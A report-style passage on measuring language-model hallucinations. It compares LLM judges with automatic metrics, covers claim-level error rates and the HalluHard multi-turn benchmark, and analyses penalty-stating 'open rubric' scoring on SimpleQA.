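Valjakka and colleagues had seven language models label the same answers. Under a strict prompt, the models were to count any claim that the reference answer did not support as a hallucination. Under a factual prompt, they followed the annotators' rule. The study also included older automatic methods. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, BERTScore measures how similar their meanings are, and an entailment model checks whether the answer follows from the reference.

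The table combines the results for the three models that wrote the answers. "False alarms" are sound answers labeled as hallucinations.

| Source of labels | Hallucination rate | False alarms | Missed hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 86% | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 48% | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict prompt | 49% | 84 | 43 |
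| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 44% | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B, strict prompt | 57% | 216 | 108 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual prompt | 19% | 26 | 260 |
| ROUGE-L | 30% | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 47% | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment model | 96% | 468 | 6 |

The hallucination rate for the same 900 answers ranges from 19% to 96%, depending on the source of the labels. Even a plausible rate can come from bad labels. BERTScore mislabeled about 30% of the answers, and its rate of 47% is close to the human figure only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

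Most of the false alarms under the strict prompt seem to come from true details that the reference answer leaves out. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from answers, the share of sound answers labeled as hallucinations fell from 53% to 23%. More capable judges did not necessarily avoid the problem. GPT-5.4 had far more false alarms under the strict prompt than Claude Opus 4.7, which apparently did not flag true additions even when told to count them as hallucinations. The study did not establish why the two models differed.

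This affects comparisons of a model before and after post-training. If a developer tunes the model to give fuller replies, a strict judge will find more "hallucinations" even if every added detail is true.

The human labels come mainly from one person, and the three models are small by current standards. But GPT-5.4's error counts under the two prompts differ too much for either weakness to plausibly explain the gap.

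### Long answers

Labels become less reliable as answers get longer. With the factual prompt, the three best judges in the audit disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A single label is also a poor description of a reply with a dozen facts, one of them false.

For long replies, researchers therefore often split the text into individual claims and check each one. They can report the share of claims that are false or the share of replies that contain an error. The share of replies with an error depends heavily on length. If 10% of a model's claims are false and its errors are independent, a reply with 5 claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply with 10 claims has a 65% chance.

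The share of claims that are false and the share of replies with a major error can rank models differently. In OpenAI's figures for typical ChatGPT use, 12.7% of o3's claims were false, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's replies contained a major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. One likely reason is that o3 made about one more claim per reply (8.8 compared with 7.8).

A model can improve on both measures by saying less. Suppose a reply contains eight claims that are each 97.5% likely to be true and two that are each 50% likely. On average, 1.2 of the ten claims, or 12%, are false. If the model leaves out the two doubtful claims, the average falls to 2.5%, but the reader also loses one true claim on average. This is like abstaining on a short question, except that the reply doesn't show that anything was left out.

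OpenAI's count of correct claims per reply helps show that gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o partly by making fewer claims, while gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 mainly by having a lower error rate.

Counting correct claims has a weakness too, because it gives an obvious fact the same weight as a useful one. A model could add ten trivial truths to a reply with ten claims, which would halve its error rate and raise its count of correct claims.

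### Hallucinations over several turns

Models with web search now do very well on many factual tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reaches about 95% on SimpleQA, close to the limit set by that test's faulty questions. The HalluHard test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each reply, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. Each conversation has three turns, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

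The prompts require the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims. For the three subjects other than programming, a judging system then checks the replies in four steps:

1. It extracts claims that come with a source.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. It downloads full web pages and PDFs and selects the relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

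A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. In one example, a model cited the right paper but claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper specifies that the answers should not change over time. An automatic checker that reads only search snippets could easily miss this error. For programming, the judge assesses each reply as a whole and looks for invented packages, imports and functions.

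Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate on HalluHard, about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. The Decoder gives a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. These rates are far higher than the 4.5% of false claims that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking in ChatGPT use, partly because Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects with many obscure details. A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination in HalluHard but not in OpenAI's figures.

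To check the judge, two postgraduate students labeled more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The judge agreed with them on whether the source was right for 97% of the claims and on whether it supported the claim for 88%. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. This agreement is high enough to trust a difference between 30% and 60%, but not to rank models that are a few points apart.

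Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations became more common in later turns, as models built on their earlier mistakes. Abstaining in the first turn might therefore prevent several later errors, a benefit that single-question tests cannot measure. The study also found that reasoning reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning effort did not reliably reduce them further.

HalluHard's rate also depends on how many claims a model makes. The calculation leaves out abstentions and claims without a source, because the judge has nothing to extract from them. Suppose 6 of a model's 20 claims fail the check, for a rate of 30%. If the model had left out 8 doubtful claims, including 5 of the failures, its rate would be about 8%, but it would have made 11 supported claims instead of 14. Fan and colleagues mention another test, KnowMT-Bench, that checks whether replies include the facts a good answer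 must contain. That check would penalize a model for leaving out too much.

### Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

Separate hallucination tests may have little influence on developers if the best-known benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four public leaderboards and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. These include GPQA, which has no "I don't know" option, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. On SWE-bench, a model that admits it cannot find a repair scores the same as one that submits a faulty repair.

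The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore receive some credit, but less than an answer that contains invented facts.

Some benchmarks measure uncertainty in other ways. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside its main score, accuracy. Stanford's HELM project has a social bias test in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but the test isn't part of HELM's main leaderboard.

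Kalai and colleagues consulted these leaderboards in June 2025, before AA-Omniscience became part of Artificial Analysis's main index.

### Stating the penalty in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. The rule could be a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, or 75% credit for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. These two rules are equivalent because under both, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

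A test of how this changes the incentive to reduce hallucinations used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models from late 2025 or earlier. It applied a simple consistency check, in which a model answers each question twice and compares the two answers. If they agree, the system gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

The table shows average scores per question. With no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy.

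| Model | Consistency check | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
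| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the check lowered accuracy for all four models. The share of all responses that were wrong is the difference between the first two scores. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 per 100 questions, and correct answers fell from 49 to 42. Across the four models, the check reduced wrong answers by 10 to 32 per 100 questions and correct answers by 3 to 13. A developer who wanted to rank high on an accuracy leaderboard would have a reason not to use it.

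Once the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty. When the stated rule had no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the system picked the better of the two answers instead. The gains of 1 or 2 points in that column therefore come from a different procedure. The results still illustrate the proposal fairly, because only a system that is given the penalty can choose between a best guess and an abstention.

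The results for a penalty of 1 help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of stating it in the prompt. The check improved these scores even when the prompt did not mention the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to reward caution. Stating the penalty mattered more for models without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. It raised no model's score by more than 0.05 when the check was used.

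Stating that there was no penalty also made the comparison of knowledge fairer. When the prompt encouraged guessing, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, and it went from 12 points behind GPT-5 to 4. Much of the original gap had come from a difference in how often the models attempted an answer. But Kalai and colleagues caution that the experiment is not a controlled ranking of the models, because they used default settings and did not equalize costs.

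They also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at both penalties, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Unstated penalties and hedges

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. Such questions can also test whether a model can infer how serious a mistake would be without being told. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit.

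A model might also follow a stated rule well but still guess when no rule is given. Wang and colleagues found something similar. Their trained model stopped abstaining on unanswerable questions after they removed the instruction to abstain. A developer could put a penalty in the system prompt, but a single penalty would not suit both the acronym and elevator examples. Testing each model with and without a stated penalty would show how much its caution depends on the instruction.

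The proposal also keeps the three grades of correct, wrong and no answer, with no separate grade for hedges. Suppose the stated threshold is 75% and a model is 60% sure that a bridge opened in 1912. Under the rule, the model should abstain, although "probably 1912, but check" might be more useful to the person asking. If the model gives that reply and the year is wrong, a grader that ignores hedges will penalize it as much as a confident mistake. Kalai and colleagues suggest adapting existing tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess".
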